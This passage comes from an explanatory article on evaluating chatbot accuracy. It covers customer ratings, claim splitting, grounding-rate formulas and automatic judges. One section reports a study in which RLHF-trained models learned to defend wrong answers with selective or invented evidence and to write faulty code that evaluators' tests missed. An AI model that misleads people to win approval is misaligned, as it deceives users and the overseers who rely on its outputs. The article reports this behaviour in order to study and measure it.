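A correlation that close to −1 would be very surprising across thousands of individual answers on a five-point scale. It more likely compares the averages of the four products, and with only four points, one unusual product can change the result a lot. Liu, Zhang and Liang also offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to prefer errors. Some of the systems copied or closely paraphrased their sources. Copied sentences usually match the cited page but may have little to do with the question, so readers find them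 less helpful. A bot that wrote more freely would seem more useful but cite less accurately.

The percentages describe products from early 2023 and are not a guide to current ones, but the explanation could apply to any bot that answers from documents. A shop that chose between two versions of its returns bot by customer satisfaction alone could pick the one whose answers match its returns policy less closely.

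### Training a model on approval

Ratings become less reliable once a developer uses them to train the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model rates highly. An answer can earn a higher rating by being more correct or by looking more correct to raters, and RLHF rewards both.

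In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF was real. They gave a small model, Llama 2 7B, questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. They trained one version with a reward model built from careful human evaluations of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. In a third experiment, they trained a different small model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

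People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, the researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each.

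| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preference votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only the problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which problems it failed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed.

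The evaluators' comments helped explain why. After training, the model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with consistent arguments that contained subtle reasoning errors. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues used models far weaker than today's, and the programming reward only imitated how people check code. The time limit also mattered, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. An employee with the shop's three-sentence policy open would catch many more errors. A customer may be in a worse position than the evaluators, with no passage to check and no bonus for being right. The version trained on Chatbot Arena votes is the closest to what a company would get by training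 a bot on its own thumbs-up data. After that training, evaluators accepted 70% of the wrong answers.

### When people do resist errors

Studies disagree on whether politeness makes people more likely to believe a chatbot's errors. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, varied a chatbot's etiquette in an experiment with a difficult quiz and concluded that politeness made people less susceptible to its hallucinations. According to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024), researchers at Purdue University had earlier found misinformation in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, but people tended to trust the answers because they were polite and well written.

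These findings may be compatible. Someone can like a polite bot and still reject a wrong answer, especially in a quiz, where the aim is to be right. Politeness also differs from Liao and Sundar's small talk, Yazan and colleagues' warmth, and the fluency in the Radboud experiment. A shop therefore has no good reason to make its bot curt in the hope that customers will be more careful.

People also caught many errors in the other experiments. Before the training, Wen and colleagues' evaluators did not accept more than half of the wrong answers to the reading questions. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations with the model. The posts improved greatly when the model had debunked a conspiracy theory and changed little when it had promoted one. The posts were therefore a better guide to the truth than how informative participants had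 found the model.

### What a shop can learn from its ratings

Even if customers do penalise errors, the penalty may be too small to show up in an approval rate. Suppose that the returns bot's customers give a thumbs-up to 80% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, the approval rate is:

approval = (1 − w) × 80% + w × 70%

Suppose a shop's customers give a thumbs-up to 80% of its chatbot's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. When 5% of answers are wrong, approval is 79.5%. If that share triples to 15%, approval falls only to 78.5%. The shop would need about 26,000 ratings from before the increase and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level. If the shop had also made the bot friendlier, and this had raised both thumbs-up rates by five points, approval would have risen to 83.5% while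 the share of wrong answers tripled.

Reading only the answers with a thumbs-down would not help much either. If 50 of 1,000 rated answers were wrong, customers would reject 15 of the wrong answers and 190 of the correct ones. Only 7% of the rejected answers would be wrong, barely more than the 5% in a random sample. The other 35 wrong answers would have a thumbs-up. The rejected answers would be more useful if the gap between the two approval rates were larger, but a shop can't assume that its customers are that good at spotting wrong answers.

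Ratings collected right after a reply can also miss errors that users discover later. Jake Moffatt, the Air Canada passenger, bought his tickets after reading the chatbot's reply and discovered the problem only when the airline refused him a refund. A survey at the end of the chat would have reached him while he still believed the answer. Cursor's users, by contrast, were already being logged out when they wrote to support, so they had a reason to question the explanation and soon complained in public. A refund dispute or a second message about the same problem may therefore reveal more errors than an immediate rating.

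A written comment such as "Your website has this as 30 days" is also more useful than a bare thumbs-down, because it gives the shop a specific claim to check. Customers are the best judges of whether a reply was confusing, rude or too long, or left their question unanswered. An approval rate can track these problems even if it is a poor measure of how often the chatbot gets deadlines wrong.

A shop can test how well its ratings reflect errors before relying on them. It could adapt the design of Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), who showed 419 people genuine answers, answers with minor hallucinations or answers with major ones, either with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The shop could take answers its staff have already checked against the policy, add small and large errors to some of them, and ask people who don't know the policy to rate them all. If a wrong deadline lowers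 an answer's approval by only a point or two, the shop should not treat a steady approval rate as a sign that its bot is still accurate.

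## How a grounding rate is calculated

Calculating a grounding rate takes several steps, none of which relies on customers noticing mistakes. The evaluator splits each answer into claims, rewrites any claim that makes no sense alone, drops anything that nobody could check, and chooses the evidence set. Each remaining claim then gets a verdict, and the evaluator combines the verdicts into one number. For a single answer, that number is:

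grounding rate = supported claims ÷ checkable claims

The returns bot's Answer A, with its 90-day error, scores 3/5, or 60%, and Answer B scores 3/3, or 100%. But every step of the calculation involves a choice, and a different choice can change Answer A's score by tens of percentage points.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A sentence is usually too large a unit to score. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims. Evaluators therefore split sentences into separate claims, usually with a language model. The instruction can be very short. According to *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024), the evaluation tool Ragas prompted its model to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer".

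An instruction as loose as that allows several ways of splitting Answer A:

| How the splitter divides Answer A | Supported | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three whole sentences | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Five overlapping claims, such as "returns within 90 days" and "returns within 90 days with a receipt" | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Five separate claims | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Seven smaller claims, adding "customers can return items" and "the shop gives refunds" | 5 of 7 | 71% |

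Overlapping claims lower the score by repeating the 90-day error, while very small claims raise it by adding statements that would be true of almost any shop.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on biographies written by 12 language models. When a language model was prompted to split GPT-4's biographies, it produced between 36 and 78 claims per biography, depending on the prompt and the examples in it, but the share of supported claims varied only from 51% to 56%. With a grammar-based parser, the share fell to 36%, partly because the parser produced statements such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT and the smaller model Alpaca 65B under every prompt, but lower than both with the parser. A shop that compares two versions of its bot should therefore use the same splitter for both,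 since changing the splitter could shift the score by five points even if the bot stayed the same.

A splitter can also add claims that the bot never made. If it added "the shop emails receipts" to Answer A, the score would fall to 3/6. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This raised GPT-4's score under their most detailed splitter from 51% to 57%, although it removed fewer than two of the 78 claims per biography.

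Refusals probably explain most of that rise. The data included replies in which a model declined to write a biography, and the splitter turned these into claims too. GPT-4 had declined about 12% of biography requests in Min and colleagues' tests. The score is an average over biographies, so a refusal with one or two nonsensical claims counts as much as a full biography.

Discarding invented claims doesn't recover claims that the splitter missed. If the splitter left out the claim about five working days, Answer A would score 3/4, or 75%. *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes a separate completeness score, which estimates whether the claims cover everything in the original text.

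### Making each claim readable alone

Claims in a conversation often depend on what came before. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". The full claim is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. It has to include the album's release as well as his name, because Harrison was 25 for only a year.

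Adding context from the question to a claim before checking it can change the score. Suppose a customer asks the returns bot whether a sale jacket can be returned, and the bot replies, "Yes, within 30 days." Read alone, "within 30 days" matches the policy, so the answer scores 1/1. But the full claim is that customers can return a sale jacket within 30 days. The policy doesn't allow returns on sale items, so the answer should score 0/1.

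Rashkin and colleagues had people rate answers in two stages. Raters first read the conversation and the answer without the source document and decided whether they could understand all of the answer. The researchers hid the source because raters might otherwise have used it to fill gaps in an unclear answer. Raters saw the source only if the answer was clear, and then decided whether it supported everything in the answer.

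The share of understandable answers that the source fully supports can look too good if a publisher leaves out how many answers were understandable. One small model in the study gave understandable answers to 43% of questions, and the source fully supported 83% of those answers. This means only about 36% of all its answers were both understandable and fully supported.

### Leaving out what nobody can check

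The splitter should leave out "Happy to help!" because it is not a claim about the shop. If the splitter passed it on and the judge marked it not found, Answer A's grounding rate would fall to 3/6. A useful test is whether some document could show the statement to be wrong. The evaluator should drop "Our policy is generous", which is an opinion, and "it's worth using tracked post", which is advice. It should keep "You must use tracked post", which is a rule, and "We'll send the refund to your original payment method", which describes what the shop does.

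Opinions can lower the score of a bot that copies its sources faithfully. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by the search chatbot Perplexity that Wikipedia did not support, and found that five were subjective. In one, Perplexity had copied a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as if it were fact.

How irrelevant claims are counted can matter even more. Raters in the same study could mark a claim as irrelevant to the request instead of checking it, but the published scores keep these claims in the total. Perplexity scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% without the irrelevant claims. A shop can avoid this problem by checking every factual claim against the evidence and scoring relevance separately.

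### Choosing the evidence set

The evidence set could be the passages the bot retrieved or everything the shop has published. If the search step fetched only the rules on refunds and sale items, the receipt rule would be missing from the evidence and Answer A would score 2/5, or 40%. If the evidence set were instead everything the shop has published, including a payments page where the shop promises refunds within five working days, the score would be 4/5, or 80%.

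Checking an answer against the retrieved passages shows whether the bot kept to the text it was given, which helps a developer find the cause of an error. It matters more to the customer whether the shop's rules support the answer, which an evaluator can check against the full set of documents. An evaluator could also use the pages that an answer cites, though citations have their own problems.

Searching too little of the evidence can make a supported claim look unsupported. In Min and colleagues' study, raters marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported. Arbore's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, but the newspaper's page does. Similarly, a shop's rule on sale items might appear only on a page about promotions.

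The evidence can also contradict itself. If one page gives customers 30 days and a newer one gives them 14, the evaluator has to decide which page counts before giving any verdicts. The evaluator also needs the policy that was in force when the bot answered. A March reply that correctly gave the limit as 30 days is still correct even if the shop cut the limit to 14 in April.

### Turning verdicts into a score

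The usual grounding rate counts both not-found and contradicted claims as failures. A more lenient score counts only contradicted claims as failures. Under that rule, Answer A scores 4/5, because its claim about five working days no longer counts as a failure.

The lenient rule inflates scores when there is little evidence to check against. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, an evaluation tool that applies this rule. Systems that retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness, while a system that received no passages scored 0.978 because there was no evidence to contradict its answers. A shop whose search step often found nothing could therefore score higher than one whose search worked.

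A score's name and formula don't reliably show how it treats claims not found in the source. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, defines faithfulness as the number of truthful claims divided by the total number of claims. Ragas' *Faithfulness* page defines it as the number of supported claims divided by the same total. The two formulas look almost identical, but they treat not-found claims differently.

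Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* page describes a third calculation for Ragas, which divides the number of contradicting statements by the total. This description may be imprecise, since the page refers readers to Ragas's own documentation. A developer can find out which calculation a tool uses by running it on an answer with known verdicts. Assuming the tool judges each claim correctly, Answer A would score 0.6 if the tool counts supported claims, 0.8 if it counts all claims the policy doesn't contradict, and 0.2 if it counts contradicted claims.

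### Combining several answers

A shop needs a rate for many answers, not just one. Suppose it checks m answers, and that answer i has nᵢ checkable claims, of which sᵢ are supported. The three common ways to combine them are:

pooled rate = Σ sᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ

average rate = (1/m) × Σ (sᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

wholly grounded rate = number of answers with sᵢ = nᵢ, divided by m

Answers A and B contain eight claims, six of them supported, so the pooled rate is 75%. Answer A's rate is 60% and Answer B's is 100%, so the average rate per answer is 80%. Only Answer B is wholly grounded, so the wholly grounded rate is 50%.

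The gap between the pooled and average rates can be much larger when answers differ in length. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 short answers with two supported claims each, and ten long answers with ten supported and ten unsupported claims each. The average rate is 95% because it weights every answer equally. The pooled rate weights every claim equally, and it falls to 74% because the ten long answers contain more than half of the claims. A shop that wants to know how many customers received an unsupported claim needs the wholly grounded rate, which here is 90%.

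An answer with no checkable claims makes the average rate ambiguous. Suppose the returns bot gives a third reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that." Its score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The average is 80% if the evaluator leaves this reply out, 53% if they count it as 0%, and 87% if they count it as 100%.

Recording refusals and corrected premises as zeros can badly distort a published grounding rate. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) tested a question-answering system on 150 questions from FreshQA, many of which rest on false premises. The system correctly denied the premise or declined to answer in 116 cases, and each was recorded as having zero supported claims and zero unsupported ones. Across all 150 questions, groundedness was 19.2% and the hallucination rate was 3.5%. On the other 34 answers alone, groundedness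 was 84.5% and the hallucination rate was 15.5%. The zeros lowered both rates, so the system looked much less grounded but also much less prone to hallucination.

Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average but recommend publishing the share of refusals and the average number of claims beside the score. Otherwise, a bot could raise its score unnoticed by answering only easy questions or by writing less.

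### How answer length changes the rate

The longer an answer is, the more chances it has to include an unsupported claim. If each claim has a probability p of being supported, and errors are independent of one another, then all n claims in an answer are supported with probability pⁿ. The chance of at least one unsupported claim is:

1 − pⁿ

If 98% of claims are supported, a ten-claim answer has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing at least one unsupported claim.

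| Claims in the answer | Chance of at least one unsupported claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 61 | 71% |

The last two rows match the average lengths of the ChatGPT and GPT-4 biographies in Min and colleagues' study, about 35 and 61 claims. A support answer is usually much shorter, but even at ten claims per answer, the shop would need 99.5% of claims to be supported for 95% of answers to be fully grounded. At that length, a vendor could truthfully advertise a 2% hallucination rate for a bot that gives nearly one customer in five an answer with an unsupported claim.

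Errors are rarely independent, though. If the returns bot reads the wrong policy page, several of its claims are likely to be wrong at once. The share of answers affected then depends on how many errors each bad answer contains:

share of answers affected = unsupported claims per answer ÷ unsupported claims per affected answer

The numerator of this fraction is an average over all answers, including those without errors. Suppose 1,000 answers contain ten claims each, and 200 of the 10,000 claims are unsupported. The average is 0.2 unsupported claims per answer, and the claim-level rate is 2%. If each bad answer has one unsupported claim, 200 answers are affected, or 20%. If each has five, 40 are affected, or 4%, and if every claim in a bad answer is unsupported, only 20 are affected, or 2%. The same claim-level rate can therefore correspond to an answer-level rate anywhere from 2% to 20%,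 so a shop should count the affected answers directly.

Min and colleagues found signs that errors cluster in ChatGPT's biographies. The share of supported claims fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start. The researchers suggest that early mistakes lead to later ones, and that models have seen facts such as a person's nationality more often than the details that come later.

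Clustering reduces the number of customers who get a wrong answer, but each of them gets more wrong claims. It can also make errors easier to fix, since one missing page may cause dozens of them.

Very short answers cause a different problem, because one changed verdict moves the score by 50 points in an answer of two claims, compared with 10 points in an answer of ten. Haque and colleagues report a groundedness of 66.9% on 50 questions about global statistics, compared with 78.8% to 86.4% on their other question sets (leaving out FreshQA's denials). They attribute the low figure to short answers of two or three claims, in which a small difference in units or in the year of the data counted as a hallucination.

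Short answers make a score less stable, but they don't bias it up or down. With roughly 125 claims, chance alone could move the result by about eight points either way, or more if errors cluster. The mismatched units and years better explain the low score, and some of them may have been real failures. If a customer asks for this year's figure and the bot gives last year's, the answer is wrong even if the two numbers are close. When a shop's bot answers in one or two sentences, a single answer's score means little, and a reliable rate requires many answers.

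### The main definitions

Rashkin and colleagues call their measure Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement passes if a reader would agree that "According to the source, [statement]." The source can support a statement without containing the same words. For example, a list of the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films supports a claim about their total. In the researchers' own tests, one unsupported detail failed a whole answer, so the result was the share of answers that were wholly grounded.

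FActScore, the measure by Min and colleagues, gives partial credit instead. It is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, averaged over all answers except refusals. The researchers used Wikipedia as the evidence, but their formula works with any source that users trust. The formula assumes that every claim matters equally, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that nobody could dispute whether a claim is supported. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions.

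*Ragas* (2023) applied a similar idea to chatbots that retrieve documents, using the retrieved passages as evidence. Its faithfulness score is now the measure developers are most likely to encounter. Databricks offers it as a ready-made scorer, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula. AIS and FActScore are older research measures, but current tools are still based on the "according to" test and on splitting answers into small claims.

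Newer measures mostly add to this calculation. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends it to images, audio and video, and adds scores for citations and for how much of the relevant information an answer conveys. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, changes the weights instead. GSAR is designed for systems in which several AI agents investigate a computer failure and write a report. A claim that comes directly from a tool's output has a weight of 1, while a claim that the model inferred has a weight of 0.6. The formula is:

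S = (G + K) ÷ (G + U + ρX + K)

G, U and X are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded and contradicted claims. K is the total weight of "complementary" claims, which offer another view that doesn't conflict with the grounded ones. The number ρ (rho) sets the penalty for contradictions, and its default is 0.5.

Kamelhar gives the example of a report with five claims. Tool outputs and specific data support two claims about processor use and request rates, which have weights of 1 and 0.95. A third claim, that a networking fault is another possible cause, is complementary and has a weight of 0.85. A guess about a runaway program is ungrounded, and a claim that the problem was brief is contradicted. Both have a weight of 0.6. The score is 2.80 ÷ 3.70, or 0.757. If all five claims had equal weight and the complementary one counted as supported, the score would be 3/5, or 0.6.

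GSAR would also give the returns bot a higher score. If Answer A's three supported claims have a weight of 1 and its two unsupported claims count as inferences, it scores 3 ÷ (3 + 0.6 + 0.3), or 77%. Inferences have low weights, so they lower the score less than they would in a plain count.

| Measure | What gets a verdict | How the verdicts combine | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | The whole answer | Every part must have support | Fail | Pass |
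| FActScore | Each claim | Average share supported, without refusals | 60% | 100% |
| Ragas faithfulness | Each claim | Share supported | 60% | 100% |
| GSAR | Each claim | Weighted by kind of evidence | 77% | 100% |

The penalty for contradictions is GSAR's least convincing part. Kamelhar keeps contradicted claims in the denominator so that they lower the score, but at the default setting a contradicted claim counts half as much as an ungrounded claim of the same weight. The 90-day error therefore lowers Answer A's score less than the invented five working days. Raising ρ to its maximum of 1 only makes the two kinds of claim count equally.

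The complementary class can also give credit to claims without evidence. Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a set of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, 44% of the claims that the checkers had labelled as lacking enough information went into the complementary class and so raised the score. Kamelhar presents the class as an advantage because it lets more reports through. That may suit engineers who want to see several possible causes of a failure, but a customer needs the shop's actual rule.

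Kamelhar also compared GSAR's scores with grades from a separate language model. For single claims, the correlation was 0.53 under one grading prompt and 0.25 under another. For summaries made to include unsupported statements, it was about −0.25 under both, so higher GSAR scores tended to go with slightly worse grades. Each comparison used only 50 examples and no human graders, but the results give a shop little reason to replace a plain count with GSAR.

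### Weighting claims by severity

A plain grounding rate gives a wrong return deadline the same weight as a wrong founding year in a greeting. Suppose two versions of the returns bot each make five claims: the shop's founding year, the return window, the receipt rule, the refund method and the rule on sale items. The first version gets only the founding year wrong, while the second gets only the return window wrong, telling customers that they have 90 days to return an item. Both score 4/5, but only the second version's error could lead a customer to miss the deadline and lose the refund.

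A shop can give each claim a weight w for the harm it would do if it were wrong:

severity-weighted rate = total weight of supported claims ÷ total weight of all checkable claims

Suppose the claims that decide whether a customer can return something (the deadline, the receipt and the sale rule) each have a weight of 5. The refund method has a weight of 2 and the founding year a weight of 1, for a total of 18. The version with the wrong year scores 17/18, or 94%, while the version with the wrong deadline scores 13/18, or 72%.

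Even a weighted rate lets correct claims offset a dangerous one. If the second version also stated three other important rules correctly, its score would rise to 28/33, or 85%, but the customer would still miss the deadline. The shop should therefore also count the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim of the highest weight. Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada was over a single claim about when he could apply for the lower fare, and adding accurate sentences to the answer would not have helped him.

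The weight should depend on what happens to someone who believes the claim, not on the verdict. Not-found claims can be as harmful as contradicted ones. Cursor's support bot, for example, lost customers by inventing a login rule when the company had no such policy. Errors in the shop's favour also deserve a high weight. If the bot told customers that they had 14 days instead of 30, some would keep goods they could have returned, and they would have no reason to complain.

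Two careful people could choose different weights. Staff who handle refunds are well placed to set them, because they know which misunderstandings cost money. They should set the weights before seeing any scores; otherwise the shop could choose weights that make its bot look better. Publishing the plain rate beside the weighted one shows readers how much the weights change the result.

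## How automatic judges decide whether a claim is supported, and how often they err

The accuracy of a grounding rate depends on the accuracy of the verdicts used to calculate it. A shop's staff can't check every answer its bot gives, so the shop needs an automatic judge, a program that compares a claim with the evidence set and returns a verdict. Some judges are small models that cost almost nothing to run, and others are large language models with written instructions. In tests against human labels, even the better judges miss many unsupported claims or flag many supported ones.

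Because a judge can make two kinds of mistake, it needs two scores:

sensitivity = unsupported claims that the judge flags ÷ all unsupported claims

specificity = supported claims that the judge passes ÷ all supported claims

A judge that passed every claim would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%. If 95% of a bot's claims were supported, that judge would still be right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a judge that passes everything, flags everything or guesses at random. Papers that treat support as the thing to detect swap the two terms, so which claims each figure covers depends on the paper.

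Developers use five main kinds of judge:

| Judge | What it reads | What it returns | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | A passage and a claim | Probabilities that the passage implies the claim, conflicts with it or does neither | Low | Missing support that is spread over several sentences |
| Small trained classifier | A document and a claim or answer | A support score | Low | Text unlike its training data |
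| Large model with a prompt | Instructions, documents and a claim or answer | A verdict, often with reasons | Often hundreds of times higher | Verdicts that change with the wording of the prompt |
| Panel | The same material, given to several judges | An average or majority verdict | The sum of its members' costs | Mistakes that the members share |
| Word-level detector | Documents, the question and the answer | A label for each word | Low | Missing many errors |

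### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates whether one text, called the premise, implies another, called the hypothesis. Developers train it on pairs labelled as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction (the two conflict) or neutral (neither). For a new pair, it returns a probability for each label.

Answer A promises a refund within five working days. The premise is the shop's policy: "Returns within 30 days with a receipt. Refunds to the original payment method. Sale items are final." The hypothesis is "Refunds arrive within five working days." A good model might return 3% for entailment, 87% for neutral and 10% for contradiction. Neutral has the highest probability, so the verdict is "not found". For the claim that customers have 90 days to return an item, contradiction should have the highest probability.

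The model could also get the refund claim wrong. The policy mentions both refunds and a number of days, so a model that relied on shared words might return entailment, or it might treat the 30 days as a conflicting deadline and return contradiction. That second error would not change the grounding rate, but it would lower a score that penalises only contradictions.

### Small classifiers trained to check claims

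According to *MiniCheck* (2024), entailment datasets contain few examples as complicated as a chatbot's answer. The paper describes a small model trained on more realistic examples. To create them, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that support a fact only when taken together. For the refund claim, one sentence might be that the shop issues refunds on the day a parcel arrives, and the other that the money takes up to five working days to reach the customer. GPT-4 then wrote a passage containing both sentences, as an example of support, and another missing one of them, as an example of no support. The researchers also took real documents and removed one sentence at a time. They combined the resulting 14,000 examples with 21,000 from an entailment dataset.

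The best version of MiniCheck, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the researchers' benchmark. The same base model trained only on entailment data, without the new examples, scored 61.4%.

HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), from the company Vectara, is another small classifier. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes its open version, which has 110 million parameters and labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. Vectara keeps the training details confidential. Neither HHEM nor MiniCheck explains its verdicts, so staff who see a flag have to find the problem themselves.

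### Large models with a prompt

A developer can also give a large language model the policy, the bot's answer and written instructions for judging it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes several prompts for this. In one, the judge must label each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or in no need of evidence, as with a greeting. It must give a reason for every label and, for "supported" and "contradictory", copy the relevant lines from the document.

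For the refund claim, a correct reply would be "unsupported", with a reason such as "The policy gives no time for refunds." If the judge wrongly chose "supported", it would have to quote a line from the policy as proof, and staff could quickly see that the line doesn't mention when refunds arrive. An entailment model gives only a score, here 3%, so staff would have no quoted line to check.

The prompt from Jacovi and colleagues has the judge assess whole sentences, so the judge should mark all of Answer A's sentence about refunds as unsupported, including the correct payment method. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), a system for generating tests of judges, has the judge assess individual claims instead. It also allows reasonable inferences from several statements, while the prompt from Jacovi and colleagues instructs the judge to be "very strict" and to accept only "straightforward, indisputable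 evidence".

The RankJudge prompt also instructs the judge to skip negative claims unless the document contradicts them. If the returns bot invented a rule that the shop doesn't accept opened boxes, and the policy didn't mention boxes, the judge would skip the claim and the grounding rate would not fall. Customers with an opened box might then give up on a valid return. A shop that adapts this prompt should remove this instruction.

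Some judges are given no evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) compares judging with and without a trusted reference by having the same three models check claims about numbers and named entities both ways. Without a reference, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training, which is little help with a particular shop's refund rules. A judge that is given evidence may still have too little for a verdict, and Kamelhar lets the judge abstain in such cases.

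### Detectors that mark individual words

LettuceDetect, from KRLabs, labels each token of an answer as supported or hallucinated. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, which builds on that design. HaluGate first classifies whether the user is asking for facts, and skips the check for other requests, such as poems. A detector then processes the evidence, question and answer, marks the unsupported tokens and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. In Answer A, it should mark "90 days" and "within five working days". Finally, an entailment model compares each marked phrase with the evidence. It removes the mark if the evidence supports the phrase, and otherwise labels the phrase as contradicted or unverifiable.

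The whole process typically takes 76 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so a shop could run it before the customer sees the reply. By vLLM's estimate, GPT-4 as a judge would take two to five seconds and cost one to three cents per request.

HaluGate is fast, but its detector alone misses nearly half of hallucinations, and about a third of the phrases it marks are actually supported. The entailment model checks only the marked phrases, so it can remove some of these false alarms but can't catch hallucinations the detector missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the complete system, so a shop would have to measure it.

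### How well judges agree with people

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark built from ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk et al., 2024) tested judges on legal answers. Legal professionals had checked the original answers, and GPT-4o then made subtle changes to create ungrounded versions. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li et al., 2024), 11 people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled summaries by ten language models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) compared judges' verdicts with human ratings of long answers.

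| Test | Size | Balanced accuracy of a small classifier | Balanced accuracy of a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | About 13,000 claims | MiniCheck: 74.7% | GPT-4: 75.3% |
| Legal answers | 316 answers | HHEM, first version: 59.5% | GPT-4o: 76.3% |
| FaithBench | 660 summaries | HHEM-2.1-Open: 51.4% | GPT-4o: 56.3% |
| FACTS Grounding, second version | 320 answers | Not tested | GPT-5: 70.1% |

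MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact, with both averaging about 75%. Checking all the claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. But GPT-4 scored 88% on one of the ten datasets and 59% on another, and MiniCheck's scores varied almost as much. A shop therefore can't assume that either judge would score 75% on conversations about returns.

Splitting sentences into smaller claims did little to improve accuracy. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while doubling the cost of using GPT-4. Measuring a claim-level grounding rate still requires separate claims, but splitting probably won't make the judge's verdicts more reliable.

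On the legal answers, a longer procedure also improved accuracy only slightly. The best method called a model three times, to list the claims in the source, list those in the answer and compare the two lists. It was 77.5% accurate, compared with 76.3% for a single question to GPT-4o, but took 26 seconds per answer instead of about two. Embedding similarity did no better than chance, as in Sinha's hardest test.

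A small classifier's performance can vary widely with the text it is tested on. Kulkarni and colleagues tested Critic, an entailment-based classifier trained on conversations. It scored 0.83 on one collection of conversations but 0.49 on another, which was worse than guessing. The language-model judge's scores varied less, from 0.66 to 0.84.

The FaithBench scores are very poor partly because Bao and colleagues chose difficult material. They ran five automatic detectors over many summaries and kept the articles on which the detectors disagreed most, so the benchmark contains few easy errors. Its scores show that a popular judge may do little better than chance where such judges disagree, but not how well it would do on ordinary answers.

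Tamber and colleagues improved on these results with a method called FaithJudge, which shows the judge model nine other summaries of the same article, with human notes on the errors in each, before it judges a new one. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best prompt without such examples. These figures exclude summaries whose errors were debatable or harmless. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries, a sensitivity of 81%, and passed 176 of 203 clean ones, a specificity of 87%.

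The gain was smaller on a less selective set of question-and-answer examples, where balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.4%. FaithJudge also needs human notes on earlier answers from the same source, which a general benchmark may not have. A shop could collect these notes more easily because its customers ask about the same returns policy every day.

### FACTS Grounding and its panel

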